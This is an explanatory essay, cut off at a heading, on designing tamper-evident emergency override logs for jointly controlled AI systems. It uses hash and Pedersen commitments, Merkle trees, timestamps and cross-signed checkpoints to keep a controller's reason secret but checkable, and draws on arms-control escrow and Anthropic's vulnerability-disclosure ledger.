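# Confidential but verifiable reasons in emergency override logs

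## Why the reason for an override may need to be both secret and checkable

An emergency override log is a shared record of each time one party to a jointly controlled AI system acted without the others' agreement. The parties, called controllers, may be states, companies or public bodies, and they must normally agree before anyone changes, runs or stops the system. An override is an exception they all accepted in advance. It lets one controller act alone in an emergency, under written conditions called the override rule, provided that it records why. This written justification and the evidence it rests on are together called the reason.

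The log entry is meant to let the other controllers judge whether the emergency was real and whether the rule allowed the action. But the emergencies that justify acting alone often involve information a controller cannot share with the others, such as an informant's identity or an unrepaired security flaw. In those cases, the controller has to keep its reason secret from the people who need to check it.

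### Joint control and its emergency exits

Joint control of advanced AI exists so far mainly in proposals. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a project in which a coalition of democratic states would build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, and split them among the founding members so that decrypting them requires the consent of two thirds of the members. The leadership of every founding member would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. The switches would guard against a takeover by the United States, which would host half the computing and hold 52% of the votes. The accompanying draft treaty contains no rule on when a member may use a switch or what the member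 must record.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a data centre in neutral hands, where two rival sides check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Normally, nothing enters or leaves unless both sides agree. But each side might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy the machines on its own, because an attack on the building could expose its secrets. The US–China deal recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further. Each country could hold kill switches for the data centres that its rival builds after the deal, according to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

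Governments have not come close to sharing control of AI systems. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Such a channel lets them warn each other but gives neither any control over the other's systems. Shared control can also arise between ordinary organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "federated governance", in which several organisations run AI agents in one environment under a common framework and none of them governs the whole.

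No AI system in operation appears to have published an override log of the kind described here. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes the nearest design, which is for city infrastructure. An engineer could stop an automated power, heating or traffic system for up to four hours when there is an immediate risk, and would have to log the stop for review. A designated municipal controller could pause the system for up to 72 hours when agreed measurements cross agreed thresholds. Mushkani tested the scheme only in simulations with synthetic data, so there are no real overrides to study. Its triggers are also easier to justify publicly, because a city can publish how many minutes a service was inaccessible more freely than anyone can publish an informant's report. Evidence about secret reasons therefore has to come from other fields, including court-ordered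 surveillance and the emergency actions of Arbitrum, a blockchain network whose security council can act without the usual vote.

One reason to let a single controller order an override is that waiting for agreement favors the least cautious party. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a scheme in which AI chips accept new rules only if a group of states, the approvers, all sign them. Unanimity makes it hard for one state to misuse the rules. It is also slow, and it lets the approver with the greatest tolerance for risk set the level of caution for everyone, since no restriction passes without that approver's signature. An override lets the most worried controller decide instead, for a short time. This is sensible when wrongly pausing would do much less harm than failing to pause. A needless pause loses a few days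 of work, but a missed one could let someone steal a copy of the weights, which nobody could then recover.

In the same analysis, Aarne and Petrie warn about powers that one party can use alone. The scheme could let any one approver extend the current rules, so that no single state could paralyse all the chips by refusing to sign an update. They point out that an approver could then sign a stricter set of rules along with everyone else, secretly extend the old set, and keep using it in some of its own data centres. Requiring more signatures, one of their remedies, would defeat the purpose of an emergency stop, so most of the protection has to come from limits on the power and from the record of its use.

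### The example: a pause at 02:14

Three controllers, A, B and C, share one AI system, and any change to it needs the approval of two of them. The one exception is the override rule, which lets a single controller pause the system for up to 72 hours if its reason falls into one of eight agreed categories, such as theft of the model weights. The controller must record the pause and the reason in the override log and disclose the reason to the others after 180 days.

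At 02:14 UTC, A pauses the system because a source inside B has reported that an employee of B is copying the weights. A does not know whether the employee is acting alone or on B's orders. Holding a vote first would have taken time, and requesting one would have warned B. The pause cuts off access to the servers that hold the weights, and A now has 72 hours before it needs a second vote to keep the system stopped.

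### Why neither full disclosure nor full secrecy works

Suppose A publishes its reason at once. B learns that somebody on its staff talks to A and can probably work out who, because few people can have known about the copying. The suspected employee also learns of the report and can destroy the evidence. Showing the reason to C alone is safer only if C keeps it from B. Disclosure also gives future informants grounds to stay silent, and it may make A hesitate to use the override the next time it should.

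Harack and colleagues describe the general form of this difficulty as a tradeoff between transparency and security. One of their examples is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspections partly out of concern that they would reveal how his security apparatus worked and so help foreign powers attack his regime. Another is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification protocol, in part because effective checks would have meant collecting information about civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets. The tradeoff is more severe when a check reveals more than the point at issue, and a mechanism that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might avoid it.

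That observation matters for A's case because B and C need little of what the reason contains. They need to know that a genuine report existed before the pause and that it fell under the override rule, but not the source's name, position or means of contact.

Full secrecy fails because A could invent emergencies. If A disliked an experiment that B was running, it could pause the system, cite theft of the weights and refuse to say more. Ten such pauses would add up to thirty days. B would have no good way to clear itself, because it would have to show that none of its employees was copying anything, and Harack and colleagues note that it is far easier to show that something exists than that it does not.

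Arms control offers some experience with such accusations. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, observe that most multinational agreements have a procedure for raising and settling doubts about compliance. They note that the process may go differently when the accusing state will not disclose the basis for its conclusion, and that disputes the existing arrangements cannot handle usually take substantial political effort to settle. They add that the same facts may lead to a public accusation or to quiet consultation, depending on the politics of the moment. If A's reason were fully secret, B and C would not even have the facts, so their judgment of A's pause would depend on how much they trusted A at the time.

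### What each party might do wrong

A has the most opportunities to cheat. It can lie about the reason, either by inventing the source or by presenting a vague suspicion as a firm report. It can pause the system first, then write a justification the next day and backdate it to 02:14. It can leave the override out of the log altogether, or fail to disclose the reason when the 180 days are over.

Secret orders can stay undisclosed through neglect as well as bad faith. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a cryptographic record for secret surveillance orders in the United States. It cites the federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith, who says that courts seal such orders for a limited time and then forget many of them, so that temporary secrecy becomes permanent in practice. Deliberate abuse also occurs. The paper describes the case of a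 Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016, accused of forging judges' signatures to keep an illegal wiretap on a love interest running for about a year.

B and C may try to extract the secret. They can guess at the reason and test each guess against what the log shows, or compare the time of the pause with their own staff and access records. They can also dispute the override in bad faith to try to force an early disclosure. B has the stronger motive, since the source is on its staff, but C might sell what it learned or trade it for a favour. Designers therefore have to treat the people the system serves as possible attackers. Frankle and colleagues treat the public this way, even though their system is meant to reassure the public, because some members of the public are criminals who want to know whether the police are watching them.

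The controllers could appoint a reviewer, an independent person or panel allowed to read the secret reason and report a verdict, but the reviewer could also misbehave. The reviewer may leak the reason, or may be captured (come to serve one controller's interests) and approve whatever A does or reject it to please B.

### What a log can show

Disclosing the reason for an override covers several pieces of information, which a log can release separately. Frankle and colleagues distinguish four kinds, shown here with their counterparts in A's case.

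| Kind of information | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | That a piece of data exists | A has filed a reason for the pause |
| Relational | How an action or record relates to other actions, records or rules | The reason falls into one of the eight categories |
| Content | What the data says | A source inside B reports that an employee is copying the weights |
| Timing | When things happened or are due | A filed the reason at 02:14 UTC and must disclose it after 180 days |

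Only the content endangers the source directly. If the log can establish the other three at the time of the pause, B and C can rule out some of A's possible misconduct without waiting 180 days. The separation is imperfect because timing is a by-product of the other kinds of information and can itself reveal information. In a small organisation, the minute of an entry may point to whoever was on shift.

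Three standard tools make such a log possible. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, which is widely used, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Anyone who recorded a document's hash last month can therefore check whether today's version is identical.

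A digital signature ties a record to its author. Each controller keeps a private signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Controller A signs its log entry with its private key, and controllers B and C check the signature with A's verification key. The check fails if anybody alters the entry afterwards or tries to write one in A's name without A's key. However, the signature proves only that somebody used A's key, so anyone who stole the key could sign as A.

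An append-only log accepts new entries but lets nobody change or delete old ones unnoticed. A common way to build one is to chain the entries together with hashes. Let *e*ₙ be the *n*th entry and *H* the hash function. The log then computes

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ followed by *e*ₙ),

so that each new hash depends on the previous hash and, through it, on every earlier entry. If A rewrites entry 40 when the log has reached entry 60, hash 40 changes, and so do all the hashes up to number 60. B and C need only have kept the latest hash to notice. They also have to compare it with each other, because whoever runs the server could otherwise show one history to B and another to C. In the system of Frankle and colleagues, the participants could maintain the log together, or they could leave it to a smaller trusted group or a single institution.

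The chain also limits backdating. A's entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so A cannot have completed it before that earlier entry existed. If B and C sign the new hash as soon as they receive it, A must have written the entry by then. These limits hold whatever A's computer clock showed. The first is loose when entries are rare, but the second matters more here because it stops A from writing a reason on Thursday for a pause on Tuesday and backdating it.

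None of these tools makes an entry true. Frankle and colleagues note that technology alone cannot force a log to match events in the world. Some omissions are easy to catch. B and C notice when the system stops at 02:14, and they can ask why if no entry appears. An override with no visible effect, such as a quiet change to who may read certain files, could go unrecorded for much longer. An invented source is harder still to detect, since a false reason with a valid signature and a correct place in the chain passes every check described so far. The log can still prevent A from changing its account later, provided that the entry fixes the reason at 02:14 without showing it. The usual way to do this is with a commitment, a short string that matches one text and no other.

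## Sealing the reason when the override happens

Controller A seals its reason by publishing a commitment to it when the pause happens and keeping the text secret. B and C can then check whatever A discloses 180 days later against that fixed commitment.

### From the text to the log entry

The sealing takes five steps:

1. A writes the reason as a text *m* in a format that the controllers agreed on beforehand. It has fields for the category of emergency, the suspected employee, the minute of the report and the hashes of any evidence files, as well as A's own name and the number of the log entry.
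2. A's computer draws a fresh random value *r* of 256 bits.
3. It computes *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. This *c* is the commitment.
4. A signs *c* together with the time and the version number of the override rule.
5. A sends the signed entry to the override log and stores *r* and *m* somewhere safe.

To open the commitment, A hands over *r* and *m*. B and C compute *H*(*r*, *m*) themselves and compare the result with the *c* in the log. If A loses *r*, nobody can check the reason, so A needs to back up *r* as well as the text.

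The agreed format matters because one stray space would change the hash and make an honest A look dishonest. The log of decisions about AI agents that Shaw (2026) studies in *No Decision Without a Record* avoids this problem with canonical JSON, a way of writing data in which equal entries always produce the same bytes. A's name and the entry number belong inside *m* because C could otherwise copy *c* into an entry of its own, wait for A's opening, and then claim to have had the same information at the same time. The rule version prevents A from defending the pause under a more lenient rule that the controllers adopted later.

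*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a similar record for AI agents. Each entry cites the exact version of the authorisation that applied and replaces sensitive values with hash commitments, so that the operator can disclose the values later. A could likewise seal each field separately, with its own random value, and later reveal the category without revealing the name.

### Why the commitment needs a random value

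A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about its content. More exactly, suppose B picks two texts and A commits to one of them. The scheme is hiding if B, seeing only the commitment, can do no better than guess which text A used.

A bare hash of the reason would fail this test. Suppose A left out *r* and published *H*(*m*). B knows the format and knows that the fields allow only 8 categories, 200 staff names and 1,440 minutes in the day, which makes 8 × 200 × 1,440 = 2,304,000 possible texts. A machine that computes a billion hashes a second could try them all in about 2 milliseconds, and the text whose hash matches is A's reason. B would then know which employee A suspects and when the report arrived, which may be enough to identify the source. A free-text field would make the search harder, but nobody could say how much harder, since official reports tend to use the same phrases.

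With *r* in the hash, B also has to guess the random value. Each candidate text could be paired with any of 2²⁵⁶ values, about 10⁷⁷, and the same machine would need more than 10⁶⁰ years to try them all for one text. This protection depends on *r* being unpredictable. If A's computer derived *r* from its clock in milliseconds, and B knew the minute from the log entry, B could try all 60,000 possible values with every text in a little over two minutes. A also has to draw a new *r* for each commitment, because opening one entry reveals its *r* and would expose any other entry that used the same value.

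### Why binding needs collision resistance

A commitment is binding if its author cannot open it to two different texts. Here A is the party who might cheat, and this changes which attacks the hash function must withstand.

Preimage resistance means that nobody who sees only a hash can find an input that produces it. This protects A's secret from B but does little to restrain A, which does not start from a given hash. A chooses both the text and *r*, so before committing it can prepare two reasons, for example one describing the report from inside B and another describing an attack by outside hackers. A then varies the random values until both reasons produce the same hash. It publishes that hash, waits to see how events turn out, and opens whichever reason suits it. A's signature does not prevent this, because A signed *c* and both texts match *c*.

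Collision resistance rules this out, because it means that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. It is harder to achieve than preimage resistance because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of attempts. For a hash of *n* bits, finding an input for a given hash takes about 2ⁿ attempts, but finding any colliding pair takes only about 2 to the power *n*/2. If the controllers shortened the hash to 64 bits to save space, then at a billion hashes a second B would need centuries to find an input for A's commitment, but A could find two reasons with the same hash in about ten seconds. With the full 256 bits of SHA-256, A would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. In 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, although nobody then had a practical way to find an input for a given SHA-1 hash.

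### Secrecy for decades, binding for 180 days

Hash commitments are the simplest kind, but their secrecy depends on limits to the attacker's computing power. An attacker with unlimited power could try every *r* for every candidate text. If SHA-256 behaves like a randomly chosen function, about 37% of the wrong texts would not match *c* for any *r*, so the attacker could rule them out. No real machine could do this, but a future weakness in SHA-256 might allow a shortcut.

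Pedersen commitments avoid that dependence. They use a mathematical group, such as the points of an elliptic curve, in which raising an element to a power is easy but recovering the power from the result is hard. This difficulty is the discrete logarithm problem. The controllers fix two elements *g* and *h*. To commit to a number *m*, A draws a random number *r* and publishes

*C* = *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ.

A long reason enters the formula as its hash, read as a number. Because *h* equals *g* raised to some unknown power *x*, the published *C* is *g* raised to the power *m* + *xr*, and many pairs of *m* and *r* give the same total. For example, if *x* = 3, the pair *m* = 4 and *r* = 5 gives 19, and so does the pair *m* = 7 and *r* = 4. For every other reason, exactly one random value fits *C*, so the secrecy is perfect, meaning that B could not work out which reason A used even with unlimited computing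 power.

If A knew *x*, it could cheat by using the same sum to compute a random value that fits any reason it liked. Binding therefore holds only while nobody can find *x*, so A must not choose *h* alone. The controllers can derive *h* by hashing an agreed public phrase, so that none of them knows how *h* relates to *g*.

Hash functions can also give almost perfect secrecy. In one scheme, A draws a much longer, 1,024-bit *r* and publishes its 256-bit hash, which leaves most of *r* undetermined however much computing power an attacker has. A then applies a second, public function, chosen at random from a suitable family, to extract 256 nearly uniform bits from *r*, and masks the hash of the reason with those bits. This scheme is statistically hiding, meaning that an attacker with unlimited computing power could do better than guessing only by a margin too small to matter. To cheat, A would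 need either a second *r* with the same hash or a second reason with the same hash, so binding again rests on collision resistance.

| Scheme | What keeps the reason secret | What stops A from changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Random *r*, and a hash function that stays strong for as long as the secret matters | Collision resistance until the opening |
| Pedersen commitment | Random *r* alone | Hard discrete logarithms until the opening |
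| Statistically hiding hash scheme | Random *r* alone | Collision resistance until the opening |

No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If it hides perfectly, every possible reason must fit the published commitment under some random value, so an author with unlimited computing power could find a value that fits a different reason and claim that reason instead. If only one reason fits, an attacker with unlimited computing power could search through the possible reasons and find it. The controllers must decide whether hiding or binding may depend on the assumption that computing power is limited.

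That choice depends mostly on how long each property has to last. Binding matters only until A opens the commitment, because a method for finding collisions no longer helps A once B and C have checked the reason. Secrecy may have to last much longer, since A may withhold parts of the reason after 180 days and the source could be in danger for life. B can keep a copy of *c* indefinitely and attack it with the computers of 2060. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) calls this threat "harvest now, decrypt later" and notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. For reasons that need such lasting secrecy, the controllers should prefer a commitment whose secrecy holds against any amount of computing, even if its binding is only strong enough to last until the opening. A plain hash commitment is adequate for most other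 reasons, and B and C can check it with ordinary software.

This advantage exists only if B holds nothing derived from the reason except *c*. If A also put an encrypted copy of the text in the log, B could keep that copy and read it if the encryption were ever broken.

### What the findings of late 2026 change

Several announcements at the end of 2026 tested these choices. The first concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main US standards for agreeing on encryption keys and making digital signatures in ways that resist quantum computers. Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems much faster than expected as they grow very large. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need vastly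 more computation against the two standards than older attacks, which are already far from practical. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack gains its advantage when a size parameter, the degree, is extremely large, whereas the standardised schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG nevertheless expects the attack to improve. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

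The second set of findings bears more directly on an override log. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each company had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These flaws are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that US agencies had already said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither the companies nor the agencies said which algorithms the discoveries weaken. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement appears to cover only the published lattice work.

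The best public clue comes from an NSA advisory that lists algorithms for organisations to find in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the list that elliptic curves of about 256 bits, including P-256 and Ed25519, which are widely used for signatures, are broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. If that inference is right, and A used a Pedersen commitment on such a curve, A might be able to compute *x* and open *C* to any reason it liked, but the source's identity would stay hidden. An attacker could also forge signatures and so write entries in A's name. The part of the list that Valsorda quotes covers key exchange, signatures and certificates but no hash functions, so it gives no sign of a weakness in commitments based on SHA-256.

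The controllers should therefore base commitments on hash functions and move signatures to a post-quantum standard. CIRG also recommends hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems that let operators replace a scheme quickly. For signatures, a hybrid is straightforward: A signs each entry under two schemes, and B and C accept the entry only if both signatures verify, so a forger has to break both schemes.

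Hybrids are less suitable for commitments. If A publishes two commitments to the same reason under different schemes, A must break both to change the reason, but B can read it by breaking either one. Combining them is safe only when the secrecy of each depends on randomness alone. If a hash function begins to weaken during the 180 days, a better remedy is for A to publish a new commitment to the same *r* and *m* under a stronger function before anybody can exploit the weakness. B and C can then require the eventual opening to match both commitments.

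### Making sure that B and C see the same log

A commitment restrains A only if B and C both hold it and agree on what it is. The hash chain lets them detect a change to an old entry, but checking one entry against the latest hash requires recomputing every link in between. Many logs use a Merkle tree instead, which allows much shorter checks.

In a log of eight entries, the server hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove to B that entry 3 is in the log, the server sends an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. B hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three hashes, and checks that the final result matches the root. The proof grows slowly with the log, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or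 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose it had four entries on Monday and eight on Friday. Monday's root covers entries 1 to 4, which form the left half of Friday's tree. The server gives B the hash covering entries 5 to 8, and B combines it with Monday's root to get Friday's. If anyone had rewritten entry 2 since Monday, the result would not match. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but the method is the same. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of logs that make systems more transparent, explains that the proofs stay short because the tree grows from left to right, and that their protection against tampering depends on collision resistance, as binding does.

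An override log with a few dozen entries hardly needs a tree. The tree becomes useful if the log also records routine actions, or if B wants to show a court one entry without handing over the others.

Neither structure stops the server from keeping two logs. Suppose A runs the server and shows B a log in which entry 41 contains a commitment to a story about outside hackers, but shows C a log in which entry 41 contains a commitment to the report about B's employee. Each log has a valid chain and valid proofs, so after 180 days A can open a different reason to B and to C, and both checks succeed. A could also show C a log with no entry 41.

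B and C can expose this by comparing roots. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) uses logs in which the server signs every root it publishes, and users and auditors compare the roots they have received. Two conflicting signed roots prove that the server showed different views. Hicks reports a related result for Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that identify websites. A dishonest server cannot show inconsistent versions undetected, and nobody can frame an honest one. This protection against framing matters here because B, whose employee is accused, has a motive to discredit the log.

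Cross-signed checkpoints, each containing the current root and the number of entries, make the comparison routine. After each new entry, every controller signs the checkpoint it has seen and sends it to the other two, and none treats the entry as settled until it holds three matching signatures. If B and C have signed different roots for 41 entries, the exchange reveals the conflict within minutes. If B colludes with A and signs both versions, C can use the two signatures as evidence against B once it obtains the second.

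B might also refuse to sign so that A's override wouldn't count. The rule should therefore treat a signature as a receipt confirming what B saw and when, never as consent. A could then record that B didn't sign, and the pause would still stand.

Checkpoints also reveal when the newest entries are missing. The chain alone cannot show this, because every remaining link is still correct. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore treats integrity and completeness separately. An auditor needs a checkpoint held by another party to test the chain, and a record from an independent source to find events that nobody logged. In A's case, the access records of the servers that hold the weights could serve as that source.

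### No override without a stored entry

The controllers can also prevent an unlogged override by technical means. The servers that hold the weights would reject A's pause command unless it came with a receipt showing that the log had stored the entry, so A would have to seal its reason before it could act.

Shaw tested such an arrangement in a service that decides whether AI agents may take particular actions, such as sending an email or querying a database. The service writes each decision to a hash chain and waits until the entry is safely on disk before answering. If it cannot store the entry, it returns an error. Shaw sent the service 155,946 requests over 70 runs, most of which included one of 13 kinds of fault in the database, network, storage or other components. Every decision that a client received was in the chain.

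The wait matters because a crash could otherwise erase an entry that had already been confirmed. Shaw set the database to confirm entries slightly before writing them to disk, then crashed it in five runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received were lost, at least one in each run, and the chain still passed every check. If A's entry were lost this way, the pause would have gone ahead and A would hold a receipt, but the log would contain no trace of the reason.

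When the service was lightly loaded, the wait took about 13 of the 29 milliseconds (45%) it spent on a decision. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's chain could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second without long delays. Controllers who expect a few overrides a year could accept both figures, but a log outage is a greater concern for them. While Shaw kept the database down for 20 seconds, clients that required a stored record got an answer to only 132 of 1,380 requests. If A met such a refusal at 02:14, the copying would continue.

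The outage could be deliberate. An employee who can copy B's share of the weights may also be able to disable a log server, and B itself could disable one to block an override it fears. Shaw tested only accidental faults and assumed honest operators, so the results do not cover a deliberate attack on the log.

Letting pauses proceed when the log fails would be safer, provided the failure is recorded. Shaw's system has an option for this, in which the client writes a marker to its own disk and carries on if no answer arrives within two seconds. In tests with three of the faults, every action under this setting left an entry or a marker, and 65 left both because the service was still recording the decision after the client had given up. The controllers could add copies of the log at A, B, C and an outside host, and accept a receipt from any copy that A does not run. If none of these answered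 within ten seconds, the pause would go ahead with a signed marker, and A would have an hour to file the entry. B and C should count the markers, since a controller whose log fails every time it acts may be causing the failures.

A pause can take effect before the log has stored the entry, because a mistaken pause does little harm. An override that erases the weights or changes who may read them can do lasting damage, so the servers should refuse it until the entry is stored.

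Writing the reason takes longer than storing it. A may have only the source's message when it has to act, and a full justification with evidence could take an hour. A can seal the message as it stands, pause the system, and commit to the longer account afterwards in a second entry that refers to the first. B and C can then see which facts A had at 02:14 and which it added later. Another entry should confirm that the system stopped, because the entry for an order shows only that somebody ordered the action. In Shaw's runs, 287 requests appeared in the chain although the client never received an answer.

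### Proving when A wrote the reason

The signatures of B and C limit backdating only if they come quickly. If both controllers wait until 09:00 to sign, A has nearly seven hours to write a reason and date it 02:14.

An outside timestamp closes most of that gap. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, A sends *c* to a timestamping authority, which signs it with the current time and returns the result. The authority learns that A sealed something at 02:14 but never sees the reason. In the European Union, timestamps from a qualified provider also carry a legal presumption of integrity, as Racioppi explains.

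Racioppi's design stamps periodic checkpoints, each covering many entries, and accepts the risk that the operator could suppress an entry before the next checkpoint covers it. Shaw found that up to several hundred entries at a time were waiting for a checkpoint. Shorter intervals or signatures from other parties would reduce this risk. Overrides are rare enough for A to have each one stamped as it happens, preferably by two authorities, because anyone who could forge an authority's signature could backdate a timestamp. If the scheme behind an old timestamp begins to weaken, A can have the entry and its timestamp stamped again under a stronger scheme while the old signature is still credible.

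A timestamp proves that the commitment existed by 02:14, but not that it was new. A might have sealed a vague story about stolen weights in January and saved it for later. The controllers can prevent this by requiring each reason to include the root of the latest checkpoint, which A could not have known in January. A could also seal twenty different stories and later open only the one that fits events. To prevent that, the override rule should allow one initial commitment per override and require A to account for every commitment it has ever placed in the log, including those for overrides it called off.

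## Opening the reason later, and what happens in practice

After the 180 days, A opens its commitment by sending B and C the text *m* and the random value *r*. Each recomputes the hash and compares it with the *c* it signed for shortly after 02:14. They also check that the text contains A's name, the right entry number and the root of the checkpoint that was current when A paused the system.

A match proves that A had written exactly this text by the time B and C signed. It does not prove that the source exists or that the employee was copying anything. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because A may have swapped the suspect's name or a text editor may have changed a quotation mark. The override rule should therefore treat every mismatch as a failure to open, which gives A good reason to keep identical copies of the file in several places.

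A cannot take back an opening. Once B holds *m* and *r*, B can show the text to anyone and prove, with A's signed log entry, that A wrote it, so A cannot deny it as it could an ordinary leak. A should therefore open a reason only if it could accept the text being published.

### Opening one field at a time

If A can only open the whole text, then on day 180 it must either name the source or show nothing. A Merkle tree over the fields of the reason avoids this. It works like the log's tree over entries, except that each leaf holds one field.

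Suppose the reason has eight fields: the category of emergency, the type of evidence, the minute of the report, the suspected employee, the hashes of the evidence files, the details that tie the text to this log entry, a written account, and the source. For each field *i*, A draws a separate random value *r*ᵢ and computes a leaf

*L*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *label*ᵢ, *value*ᵢ).

A hashes the leaves in pairs until one root remains, and that root replaces *c* in the log. To open the category, A sends B the words "theft of the weights", the random value for that field and three hashes that cover the other seven fields. The random value and the three hashes total only 128 bytes. B computes four hashes and compares the last one with the root.

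One of those three hashes is the leaf of the neighbouring field. If that field held the suspect's name and A had left out its random value, B could hash all 200 staff names and find the match almost instantly, so every field needs its own random value. The leaf should also include the label, because without it A could commit to the time of one report and later present it as the time of another.

A could open the category together with the log entry. It could open the type of evidence a month later, once the investigation no longer depends on surprise, and most of the rest on day 180. The source's name could stay closed permanently. Opening the category early shows that A did not switch to a more convenient ground after B and C signed. But A could have written "theft of the weights" in the category field and left the others blank, and B would not find out until A opened them.

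If A could choose the fields freely, it could also open whatever supports its case and keep the rest closed. The controllers should agree beforehand on which fields every reason must have and when each one opens. A will also need two versions of the written account, because otherwise a single mention of the source would keep the whole account closed.

### A sealed declaration of nuclear sites

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a way to open a nuclear disarmament declaration in stages. The United States had proposed that North Korea declare all its nuclear weapons, materials and facilities at the outset, but for North Korea, that declaration could become a target list if the talks collapsed. With the escrow, North Korea could commit to the complete declaration on the first day by handing over one short hash,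 then reveal the sites step by step as the talks progressed. It would keep the openings itself, although "escrow" usually implies that a third party holds them.

The design lays a grid over the map of North Korea, with one point for every minute of latitude and longitude. Each of the 151,200 points, spaced about a mile apart, has its own leaf in a Merkle tree. At the 100 to 200 points where Philippe and colleagues expect a site, the leaf commits to a description of it. Everywhere else, the leaf commits to the statement that nothing is there. Empty leaves need random values too, since an inspector who received one as a neighbouring hash could otherwise recognise it as empty.

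Each description has two layers. The outer layer gives the site's type, coordinates and status, and the hash of the inner layer. The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. North Korea can therefore show where a storage site is before it shows what the site contains. The outer layer also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving the number. The checkpoint root in A's reason has the same purpose.

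The hash that North Korea hands over at the start proves only that it has committed to some content. Opening a leaf later proves that the site was in the original declaration, and an inspection then tests whether its description is correct. Each successful inspection makes the unopened part more credible, especially if the inspectors choose the sites at random. Suppose 10 of 150 declared sites have false inventories. Twenty random inspections would have about a 77% chance of including at least one of them. If North Korea chose the order, it could leave those ten until last. Philippe and colleagues note that it may prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive.

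Inspecting declared sites cannot reveal one that North Korea left out. The leaf for a hidden factory opens correctly as "nothing here", and no check on the tree can show that this is false. If ten factories were hidden among some 151,000 points declared empty, twenty random visits would find one about 0.13% of the time.

The inspectors therefore need a lead from outside the declaration, such as a satellite image. The United States would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether its declaration included them. A declared site could be inspected in its turn, but an undeclared one would need a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. The risk of exposure gives North Korea a reason to declare everything, but how strong that reason is depends on how well the other side can find hidden sites.

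A's reason can have the same kind of gap. A may have left out an earlier report that called the source unreliable, and the opened text would still match the commitment. A required field for contrary evidence, equivalent to the empty leaf, would help a little. If A commits to "none" in that field, anyone who later finds the earlier report can show that A signed a false statement. But a right of challenge would be more dangerous here than in arms control. If B could ask whether the reason names a particular employee, it could repeat the question for all 200 and find out who is named.

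The escrow is only a design, so it cannot show whether a state would keep opening leaves after relations soured. Evidence about real openings has to come from other sources.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

The AI company Anthropic has sealed thousands of secrets since the spring of 2026 and opened a small part of them. It uses its Claude models to find security flaws in open-source software. Attackers could exploit a flaw if Anthropic published it before the software's maintainers had fixed it, but outsiders cannot check that the flaw exists while it stays secret. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described what a new model had found when more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. The researchers therefore published hashes of some of their reports and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting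 the flaw to those responsible for the software. They added that the hashes did not prove anything about the contents of the files, which could be empty.

Their deadline ran from the day of the report, so a flaw that Anthropic had not yet reported had no due date. The override rule avoids this by counting the 180 days from the pause, which A cannot postpone.

In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of such hashes. By then it had reported 1,596 flaws. Coopersmith (2026) shared that figure with a security mailing list the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), the ledger held 7,349 entries, and the company had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those findings.

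#### What the hash covers

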